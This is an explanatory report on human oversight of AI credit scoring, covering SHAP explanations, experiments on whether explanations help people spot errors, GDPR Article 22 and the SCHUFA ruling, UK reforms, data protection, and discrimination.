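A lender with a complex model needs a way to find out what drove a particular score. Feature-attribution methods give each input a share of the score. The best known is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed.

Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example estimates that another applicant has a 12% chance of not repaying. This is above its 10% limit, so it turns her down. The average estimate is 4%, and she differs from the average applicant only in having just started a new job and paying high rent. SHAP has to divide the extra 8 percentage points between these two facts.

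SHAP gives the model one fact at a time and fills in the other with values from past applicants. With only the applicant's high rent, the model still gives 4%, because rent makes no difference for people in settled jobs. With only her new job, it gives 9%, and with both, it gives 12%. Each fact's share of the increase therefore depends on which one is added first, so SHAP averages the shares over all possible orders.

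| Order | Points added by high rent | Points added by new job |
|---|---|---|
| Rent first (4% → 4% → 12%) | 0 | 8 |
| Job first (4% → 9% → 12%) | 3 | 5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The two values add up to 8, so nothing is left over. The lender could now tell the applicant that her new job was the main reason for the refusal.

This is accurate but incomplete, and it could mislead her. If she subtracts the 1.5 points for rent from 12%, she gets 10.5%, which is still a refusal. But if her rent were average, the model would give her 9%, and a reviewer would look at her file. SHAP splits the combined effect of rent and a new job between the two, so the 1.5 points understate how much rent matters for someone with a new job.

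SHAP values depend on the comparison group, so they would change if the lender compared the applicant with approved applicants only. When several inputs carry similar information, SHAP may split the credit among them so that none looks important. It also doesn't show whether the data are correct, or whether it is reasonable to treat a new job as a risk. If her employer has given her a permanent contract and the model has no field for that, the explanation can't include it.

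The number of possible orders also grows quickly. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software uses shortcuts and approximations. A credit model can have thousands of inputs, and nobody could read a list of contributions that long, so someone has to decide which few to mention.

Górski describes some alternatives. LIME, another popular method, builds a simpler model that imitates the complex one. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the data that would have reversed the decision, which is close to what the European judges suggested. This isn't much use when the applicant can't make the change, such as becoming younger, so some methods look only for changes she could make, such as cancelling a credit card.

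### Does the reviewer know the model's reasons?

Suppose a reviewer sees only the application, the score and the recommendation to refuse. The reviewer agrees with the refusal and has to write to the applicant. The applicant's rent looks high, so the reviewer writes that it is too high for her income. This reason is plausible and the reviewer may sincerely believe it, but her new job affected the score far more. The applicant has no way of knowing that the reviewer came up with the reason after the recommendation was made.

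A reviewer with a SHAP table can explain a decision better, but the reasons then come from the software. The reviewer chooses the ones worth mentioning, puts them into plain language and answers questions. This work is useful, but a person could do it after the decision without having to approve the refusal first.

A reviewer knows the reasons for a decision first-hand only when the reviewer actually makes it. For example, a loan officer in Chen and colleagues' study who changed a loan because of something the borrower said in their meeting could truthfully give that as the reason.

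People's stated reasons for a decision can be incomplete. Few loan officers would write in a customer's file that fatigue or a shared hometown had affected the decision, and they may not have noticed that it did. A lender can at least rerun its model with different inputs, which it cannot do with a loan officer.

That also gives lenders a simple way to check composed reasons. If a letter gives high rent as the reason, the lender can rerun the model with average rent and see how the result changes. In the example, the applicant would move from refusal to review, so rent did matter, but the same test with an average job would bring her down to 4%. A lender that checked a sample of its letters this way would soon learn whether its reviewers were describing the model or guessing.

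### Do explanations help people spot errors?

The argument for review also assumes that a person who receives an explanation can tell when the decision is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note, reports an online experiment that tested this with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant read five decisions on credit card applications, imagined being the applicant, and accepted or challenged each one. They earned money for correct answers.

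The researchers based the cases on a simple algorithm that they had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It was right to accept one applicant and right to refuse another. It wrongly refused the other three:

- One refusal relied on wrong data, a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist.
- One relied too much on a single feature. The algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit.
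- One left out a relevant feature, the applicant's £280,000 income.

Participants could spot the wrong data by comparing the explanation with the profile. To catch the flawed logic in the other two cases, they had to use their own judgment about whether the applicant was likely to pay.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation:

- The data-centric explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
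- The features-based explanation listed only the data that the algorithm had used, how important each item was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The combined explanation also listed only the data used, but gave the details from both of the other types.
- The combined explanation with a rule added the exact rule, for example that the algorithm accepts people with no recent debt collection accounts or late payments.

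The table shows the share of correct judgments with the data-centric explanation, and the difference in percentage points for each of the others.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
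| Relevant feature left out | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at noticing wrong data but much worse at noticing bad logic. Adding the exact rule to the combined explanation did not improve performance on correct decisions, and it lowered performance on all three errors by up to 12 points.

Participants did not notice this effect. With the data-centric explanation, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The other groups judged the algorithm's decisions less well, yet the share who were confident was 4 to 6 points higher. Those groups were also 16 to 18 points better at identifying the algorithm's most important feature.

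Belton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Wrong data may be easier to see in a short list, and people who see the algorithm's logic may check whether it followed its rule without asking whether the rule makes sense. They call both ideas speculative because they did not design the experiment to test them.

Telling customers that a person took part in a decision may mean little to them. In *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), every message explained that the tool did not decide alone and that it helped credit card officers find risky applications. Yet at most 46% in any group later picked the correct description of the algorithm's role, which was to flag high-risk profiles for manual review.

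The experiment tested consumers, and bank staff might do better or worse. Staff have training and see many cases, so they may know that someone who earns £280,000 is usually a good risk. But they may also be used to checking whether a file follows the rules, a habit that seems to have made the participants do worse. The experiment also covered only one product and a very simple algorithm, and it included no applicants the algorithm had wrongly accepted, an error that a lender's reviewers would need to catch.

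The evidence on professionals is less direct. The analysts in the money-mule trial found the system's written accounts helpful, but the FCA results are a reason not to treat this as proof that they made better decisions. Tian Lu found that loan officers benefit from questioning the AI, which fits the idea that people need a push to look beyond the model's logic, but the experiment did not compare types of explanation. Górski reports studies outside finance in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of methods like SHAP.

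### Justify the decision, or use a simpler model

Górski argues that lenders should give customers justifications instead of technical explanations, which can become a "regulatory fiction" that meets the law on paper and helps nobody. A justification uses the facts and the relevant legal and contractual rules to make an argument that the customer can follow and dispute. For example, the lender might tell the applicant above that it does not make unsecured loans to people who have been in a job for less than three months and spend over 45% of their income on rent, because such borrowers often fall behind. The lender would then give her own figures and invite her to correct them.

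Górski compares the lender to a judge. A judge must give reasons for a verdict, though nobody expects a description of the brain activity behind it, and "the expert said so" is not enough. Similarly, a lender should not simply report that a credit agency's score was too low.

On this view, the quality of a reviewer's reasons matters more than whether the reviewer composed them afterwards, since judges do that too. But a good justification can hide the real cause. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, a well-argued letter attributing the refusal to rent would be false, and it would not meet the American duty to describe the factors actually scored. It would also make discrimination harder to detect.

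If a lender makes the reviewer's justification binding, the stated reasons become the actual reasons for the decision. The reviewer would have to decide each doubtful case on those grounds, and approve the loan if they did not hold. This is a strong argument for human involvement, but such reviews are expensive because the reviewer must consider each case afresh instead of signing off on a score.

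Górski accepts that language models, not only people, could write justifications, although the models sometimes present false information as fact. Górski is working on adding logical rules to support the models. The argument is mainly legal, and the paper does not test whether receiving justifications helps customers challenge wrong decisions more successfully.

The other option is a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. A scorecard, for example, might start every applicant at 600 points, take off 80 for a new job and 40 for high rent, and refuse anyone below 500. An applicant with a new job and high rent would score 480 and be refused. The reasons for her refusal are exact, and she can see that fixing either problem would get her the loan. According to Górski, banks often prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, mostly because their own staff find them easier to work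 with. But a scorecard like this can't count rent only for people in new jobs, so it will sometimes misjudge people whom a complex model would get right.

With a simple model, reviewers don't have to guess at the reasons for a decision, but they may still not question them. The algorithm in the FCA experiment was a small decision tree, and the participants who saw its exact rule were the worst at noticing when the rule gave a bad result. If bank staff react the same way, a lender should show reviewers the whole application and ask for their view before showing them how the model reached its answer. A lender could test this cheaply by giving two groups of reviewers the same old files, with one group seeing the application first and the other seeing the model's reasoning first.

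## Why does data protection law call for a person?

Data protection law required human involvement in some decisions long before lenders had complex credit models to explain. A French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. A European directive extended the idea beyond the courts in 1995, and Article 22 of the GDPR has applied it since 2018 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

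People who cite data protection as a reason for human oversight often merge two arguments. The first is that a machine alone should not make important decisions about a person's life. The second is that customers should have some control over what data about them a system receives, keeps and discloses. A lender can satisfy one and fail the other. For example, its loan officers might decide every application carefully but paste applicants' bank statements into a public chatbot to summarise them.

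### How Article 22 works

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when those decisions have major consequences for someone (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the fine as the second largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has appealed (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Banks also block accounts automatically when they suspect fraud.

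The authority relied on Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, suppose the lender operates in the EU and refused the applicant because the model gave her a 12% chance of not repaying.

Article 22 applies to her if three conditions hold. First, there must be a decision, which here is the refusal of a loan. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and this lender's system refuses everyone above 10% without human review. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition, so the lender must comply even if no customer invokes it.

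There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception. It would then have to show that automation is necessary, which is presumably easier with 2,000 applications a day than with 20. If the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the lender also needs the applicant's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

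Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the lender must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. European regulators expect the person who reconsiders it to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted that passage.

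Data protection law often requires human review only after the decision, and only if the customer asks. This takes much less work than reviewing every refusal. If a lender automatically refuses 600 applicants a day and 3% contest the result, its reviewers reconsider 18 files a day.

### When the score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of who made the decision on a loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied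 information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the customer the extra information required for Article 22 decisions. The bank would have to provide it but could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

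After the ruling, an agency whose scores carry this much weight must qualify for one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The ruling also limits what a bank can achieve by adding a reviewer. If the reviewer nearly always follows the agency's score, the score probably still counts as the decision, even if a person signs the letter. The judges did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing "strongly" on it, but a lender whose reviewers reach a different result in a third of cases would have a much better argument than one whose reviewers do so in 1%.

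### What makes involvement meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a firm could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European regulators ruled this out in guidelines first adopted in 2017. As Rijo explains, the guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), contains a more detailed test. A person who is meaningfully involved should:

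- assess the decision at a point when the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants the reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. The review must also come before the firm applies the decision to the customer. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The credit committee that set the 4% and 10% thresholds in the earlier example is therefore not meaningfully involved in any applicant's case, although it affects all of them. An employee who monitors approval rates isn't either. Human-on-the-loop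 oversight that may satisfy the AI Act can therefore leave every refusal solely automated under data protection law.

In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system profiles customers by their spending and repayment history and automatically decides whether to offer them a higher credit limit. An employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that this decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The later review is a safeguard, but it doesn't change how the bank made the original decision.

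Some automatic steps are too simple to count as decisions by the system. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, a person has made the decision and the software only applies it. This reasoning probably doesn't extend to a lender's 10% cut-off. The cut-off is a fixed rule, but the model has to evaluate the applicant's personal information to produce the number that the rule uses.

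The ICO has held much the same view of reviewers for years. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, the ICO told reviewers in earlier guidance to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. The ICO also wanted firms to tell reviewers how often the system could be wrong and to encourage healthy scepticism.

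The new text is not final. The consultation on it closed in May 2026, and the ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the previous version will remain available until the new one is ready. In November the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Britain loosened the rule, and the EU may follow

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

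| | EU | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by a machine alone | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| What the firm must show | Contractual necessity, a law that authorises the decision, or explicit consent | An ordinary lawful basis for using the data, other than "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Decisions using sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
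| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest, with duties to inform in other articles | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest |

A British lender no longer needs to show that automatic refusals are necessary for a contract, but the applicant can still ask for a person to reconsider. The government can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful human involvement. These could make the test stricter or more lenient than the ICO's.

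The British safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so they do not cover a decision in which a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). Huq is writing about public authorities, but the same articles cover lenders. An applicant refused by a loan officer who relied heavily on software therefore has no right under these articles to demand that a person reconsider her case, as she would if the software alone had refused her.

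This gives firms a reason to describe their systems as tools that support human decisions. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handled digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, though 10% of large ones did. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, suggests the figures are low partly because many firms keep some human involvement and call their systems "decision support". It also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking.

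The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, but the EU has not done so. The proposal is in the same "Digital Omnibus" package as the AI Act delay, but lawmakers are handling the two separately. The Commission's text would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar complaint.

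The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow. Those negotiations could still change Article 22, but for now lenders in the EU have to follow the original version.

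### A clerk who approves every refusal

Suppose a bank sends each refusal its system recommends to a clerk, who has approved all of them so far. The bank tells customers that a person makes the decision. Legally, whether a person makes the decision depends on what the clerk does with each file.

When a clerk has reviewed only a few files, agreeing with the system every time is little evidence of careless review. If 2% of the recommended refusals are wrong, there is about a 13% chance that the first 100 files contain no errors, so even an excellent clerk might approve them all. Over 1,000 files, that chance falls to about one in 600 million. A clerk who has approved 1,000 refusals in a row has almost certainly missed some errors, unless the system's error rate is much lower than 2%.

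Even a careful reviewer can miss errors, so the regulator, the ICO, also looks at how they reached each decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the ICO's position that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says the "critical question" is whether the person can really influence the decision before it applies, or simply passes on the system's outcome.

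The bank fails this test if the clerk sees only a name, a score and a button, has 30 seconds per file and needs a manager's permission to disagree with the model. It has a better case if the clerk reads the application, has the power to approve the loan, understands the model's weaknesses and records why each refusal is justified. Such a clerk might agree with the model every time, at least for a while, and still be meaningfully involved.

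In the EU, the bank with the first clerk is making solely automated decisions, so it needs an exception and must offer human intervention. If it offered no safeguards because it thought the clerk's signature was enough, it has broken the law. In the UK, it could have automated the same refusals without an exception, provided it used no sensitive data, but it would still have broken the law by omitting the safeguards. In both places, the bank is paying for a clerk who gives it no legal protection. A small team that properly reconsiders contested refusals would probably cost less and help customers more.

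If a bank's clerk approves every refusal indicated by an outside agency's score, the bank is drawing strongly on that score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency itself then also falls under Article 22.

### Who controls the customer's information?

A different part of the GDPR, Article 5, supports the argument about information. It requires a firm to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse the data in incompatible ways. The firm may hold only the data it needs for those purposes, and only for as long as it needs them. It must also keep the data accurate and secure. These duties apply whether a person or a machine makes the decisions, and even when there is no decision at all.

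Suppose a bank employee has to answer a customer's complaint about an unpaid mortgage instalment. To save time, the employee pastes the customer's letter and three months of her transactions into a public chatbot, asks for a draft reply, and corrects it carefully before sending it. This human-in-the-loop oversight may well produce a good letter, but the customer's data left the bank before the review began. Depending on the service's terms, the chatbot's provider may store the conversation or use it to train later models.

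Personal data is hard to remove from an AI model once the model has been trained on it. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator accepted that some problems remained open, including how to remove a person's details from a trained model.

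The employee could have removed the customer's name and account number first, but this works only if every employee remembers every time. Even then, a list of payments with dates and shops may identify her. A bank can protect customers more reliably by blocking public chatbots on its network, running a filter that detects account numbers, and offering staff an approved tool whose provider does not keep the data. It should also check how the provider's system works in practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in advertising, warns organisations against relying on labels or contractual assurances alone.

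A bank might reuse what customers tell its chatbot for a different purpose. For example, a customer might explain that she will miss a payment because she is starting cancer treatment, so that the bank can arrange a payment break. If the bank later feeds the conversation into a credit model, it is using her health data for another purpose, and the strict conditions for automated decisions based on sensitive data may apply. The ICO also warns that systems can combine conversations with other signals to infer things that a person never said. Regular payments to a pharmacy and a clinic might reveal an illness.

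In another SCHUFA case, decided on the same day as the first, the CJEU held that a private agency may not keep data about people released from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register does. Germany's register deleted these entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. A lender's reviewer could hardly have solved this problem, because someone who knows about an old insolvency may find it hard to ignore, and most reviewers would have no reason to ask whether the agency should still hold the entry.

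AI agents also raise a problem of access. An agent that asks a loan applicant for a missing payslip needs the payslip and her bank statements. If the lender gives it access to the whole customer database, it can also read the records of people who have nothing to do with the application. A reviewer who approves the final payment sees the amount and the recipient, but probably not which records the agent read. In October 2026 the ICO asked businesses for evidence on how they control agents. Heaton reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

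| Problem | What a human check can do | Technical limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff enter customer data into a public chatbot | Remove obvious identifiers before sending, if the employee remembers | Blocked websites, filters and an approved tool |
| The firm keeps data too long | Set the period and approve exceptions | Automatic deletion |
| The firm reuses data for a new purpose | Judge beforehand whether the new use is compatible | Separate storage, so that other systems cannot read the data by default |
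| An agent reads more than it needs | Decide what the task requires | Access to one customer's file, for one task, which then expires |

People are most useful in data protection when they set the rules, especially when they judge whether a new use of data fits the original purpose. They are much less useful for stopping improper transfers as they happen, because software can copy thousands of records before anyone looks. Technical limits on data transfers also reduce what an attacker can steal.

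### Does the right protect anything besides dignity?

One objection to Article 22 is that it may make people feel respected without giving them better decisions. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, explain that reviewers may fail to correct a system because they rely on it too much, have too little time or know too little to challenge it. The car-loan experiment described earlier showed that people can make worse lending decisions than a machine. If the right to human intervention only adds an unreliable step, customers face delays and higher prices as a result.

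This objection is serious because the law is meant to protect people as well as respect them, and a review that corrects nothing does not protect them. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU explained Article 22 as a protection against the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination, and stressed the need to minimise errors.

Corrêa and colleagues reply partly by appealing to empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student is caring for siblings at home, and extends a deadline. A loan applicant might similarly explain that she missed payments during a divorce that is now over. The teacher does better than a fixed rule partly through compassion, but also by learning a fact that was missing from the marks.

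The right to contest a decision lets an applicant supply facts that the model lacked, as borrowers did in their meetings with the Chinese loan officers. She might show that a debt belongs to someone else. People who object are also more likely than average to have a real grievance. Review on request should therefore correct more errors per file than routine review, though it doesn't help people who don't know they can object or who give up.

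Some people would want the right even if it corrected few errors, because they think a person deserves a hearing before an institution turns them away. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. That figure doesn't measure how much longer people would wait for a loan, or how much more they would pay, to have a person decide. The argument for a hearing also doesn't justify having a clerk approve every refusal, because the applicant still doesn't get a hearing.

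Another objection is that human review reduces privacy. Bank transactions can reveal someone's religion, health problems or gambling. In a fully automatic process, perhaps no employee reads them. If reviewers had to check all 600 daily refusals in the example, they would read 600 people's spending records a day. The test for meaningful involvement adds to the exposure because it requires reviewers to consider the data behind the decision.

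Review on request largely answers this objection. Reviewers would open 18 files instead of 600, and all 18 applicants would have chosen to let someone look. A lender can also hide names, remove transactions that had no bearing on the score and log who opens each file. But it can't hide too much, because a reviewer who sees only a score and a short summary may not know enough to disagree with the score.

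## Does human review prevent discrimination?

Discrimination by a model is hard for a human reviewer to detect because the reviewer sees one applicant at a time. It seldom shows in a single file, even when the reviewer can see the whole file. It shows when someone compares how the model treats hundreds of people from different groups.

### How a model can discriminate without knowing race or sex

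A lender can delete race and sex from its data and still have a model that disadvantages women or a minority. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule or model that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

Skewed past data is one cause of discrimination. If loan officers used to refuse reliable applicants from a particular neighbourhood, a model that learns to imitate their decisions will keep refusing such applicants. Training the model on repayments instead only partly solves this, because the lender has no repayment record for the people it wrongly turned away.

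A model can also pick up proxies, which are data that stand in for a characteristic the model isn't given. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a fairly good guide to race. A model can come to rely on proxies without anyone designing it to, because if one group has repaid less often in the past, for whatever reason, any data that tracks membership of that group will slightly improve the model's predictions.

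A model can also be less accurate for one group without being harsher on average. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, half with a 3% chance of not repaying and half with a 13% chance. People in one group have long credit histories, so the model can tell the safe applicants from the risky ones. People in the other group, perhaps recent immigrants, have short histories, so the model gives all of them the average, 8%. Its predictions are right on average for both groups, but a lender that rejected everyone above 6% would approve the 50 safe applicants with long histories and nobody with a short one.

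The lender in the earlier loan example sends scores between 4% and 10% to a reviewer, so everyone with a short history would get a review. A reviewer who asked for rent receipts might find the 50 safe applicants. This is probably the strongest argument for using individual review to remedy discrimination.

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that shows how several of these problems can occur together. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and did not test them for disparate impact. One model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant with a perfect record could get a worse result because other people from her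 college had failed to repay. The Attorney General's Office alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

Earnest's models screened applicants in three automated stages. *No AI Law?*, an analysis by the law firm Hudson Cook, stresses that the state examined all three, not only the final decision. If a lender had people review only the applications that reached the last stage, those reviewers would never see the applicants its software had already rejected.

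Human discretion did not solve the problem at Earnest and may have made it worse. The company's underwriters allegedly bypassed the models without clear standards or records, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI lending* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing in the settlement, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). It agreed to stop using the default-rate variable and the immigration rule, and to report regularly to the attorney general.

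### What the argument for review assumes

Corrêa and colleagues describe correcting AI bias as one way human oversight serves fairness. According to this argument, if a model treats some applicants unfairly, a reviewer notices those cases and overrides them before the lender acts, so the final decisions are fairer than the model's.

Human review prevents discrimination only if the reviewer is less biased than the model and can recognise a pattern of discrimination from individual cases. People who claim that it prevents discrimination seldom defend either assumption.

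Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the two groups are equally likely to repay. The model approves 600 people in A and 450 in B, so B's approval rate is 75% of A's. Reviewers then read all the refusals and reverse some of them.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Reviewers reverse 10% of refusals in both groups | 640 | 505 | 0.79 |
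| Reviewers reverse 15% in A and 6% in B | 660 | 483 | 0.73 |

Reviewers who treat both groups alike improve the ratio of approval rates a little, but only because B has more refusals to reverse, so they may not have noticed any discrimination. To bring the ratio up to 0.8, they would have to reverse about 13% of refusals in each group. To make the approval rates equal while still reversing 10% of refusals in A, they would have to reverse more than a third in B. Reviewers would be unlikely to do that unless somebody had told them about the gap.

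In the last row, the reviewers made the disparity worse without refusing anyone the model had approved. They gave loans to 33 people in B whom the model had turned down, and each of those people could reasonably say that human review had helped. But they did the same for 60 people in A, so the gap grew from 150 approvals to 177. With these figures, the ratio falls whenever the reversal rate in B is less than about 55% of the rate in A. This can happen even if the reviewers don't dislike anyone in B, because they may find it easier to believe a hardship story from someone whose life resembles their own.

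The reviewers would also have trouble noticing the model's bias. Someone who reads 20 refusals would typically see about 8 from group A and 12 from group B. That split looks unremarkable, particularly to a person who doesn't know how many people from each group applied.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both premises in a large experiment on lending and hiring. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that returned 300 points. Applicants could then repay any amount from nothing to 300 points, and on average they repaid 108.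 They also spent five minutes adding up numbers, to measure how well they would do a job.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI received each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not receive gender or nationality. The researchers removed these inputs after trying software that corrects a model for bias, which didn't give satisfactory results for both characteristics at once. "Fair" here means only that the two inputs were removed, since income could still act as a proxy for gender.

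In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals took part, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources. Each chose which applicant to lend to or hire in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 474 participants to receive recommendations from the fair AI, 477 to receive them from the generic AI, and 460 to decide alone. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grades for each characteristic. The researchers also told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

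Participants followed the advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning. Afterwards they rated the two AIs as equally fair, according to the longer report on the project by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

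This weak influence was still enough to change who was chosen. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared. With the generic AI, choices were biased against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality, because Germans still tended to prefer Germans and Italians still tended to prefer Italians. These preferences affected choices about as much with an AI as without one.

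The Commission's summaries describe the same finding differently. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair. Both are true if people seldom follow either system and follow both at the same rate. The gender result is less settled. The paper describes a general switch to a bias against women under the generic AI, but in the longer report Gaudeul and colleagues say that men faced less discrimination with either AI and report the switch only among male participants.

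Without AI, bankers did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, and put more weight on income. The finding that unaided professionals are biased therefore comes mainly from the hiring half of the experiment. However, the applicants the bankers chose repaid 109 points on average, no better than a random choice would have achieved. If the bankers had always followed the AI's recommendations, they would have received about 120 points with the generic AI and 115 with the fair one. These figures are probably too high, because the models had trained on the same pool of applicants.

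The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. Most didn't know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination. They distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society, but saw their job as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. One asked whose side the decision-maker was supposed to be on, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviewees also wanted guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, both of which a bank can provide cheaply.

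Participants knew that the AI took gender into account, but this did not make them any less likely to follow it. The result is discouraging for reviews in which a clerk sees a score and a short summary, which the experiment resembles much more than it resembles reading a loan file. Participants chose between two strangers based on six facts, with a few euros at stake. They could not phone an applicant or ask for a document, so the experiment leaves out the situation in which reviewers help most.

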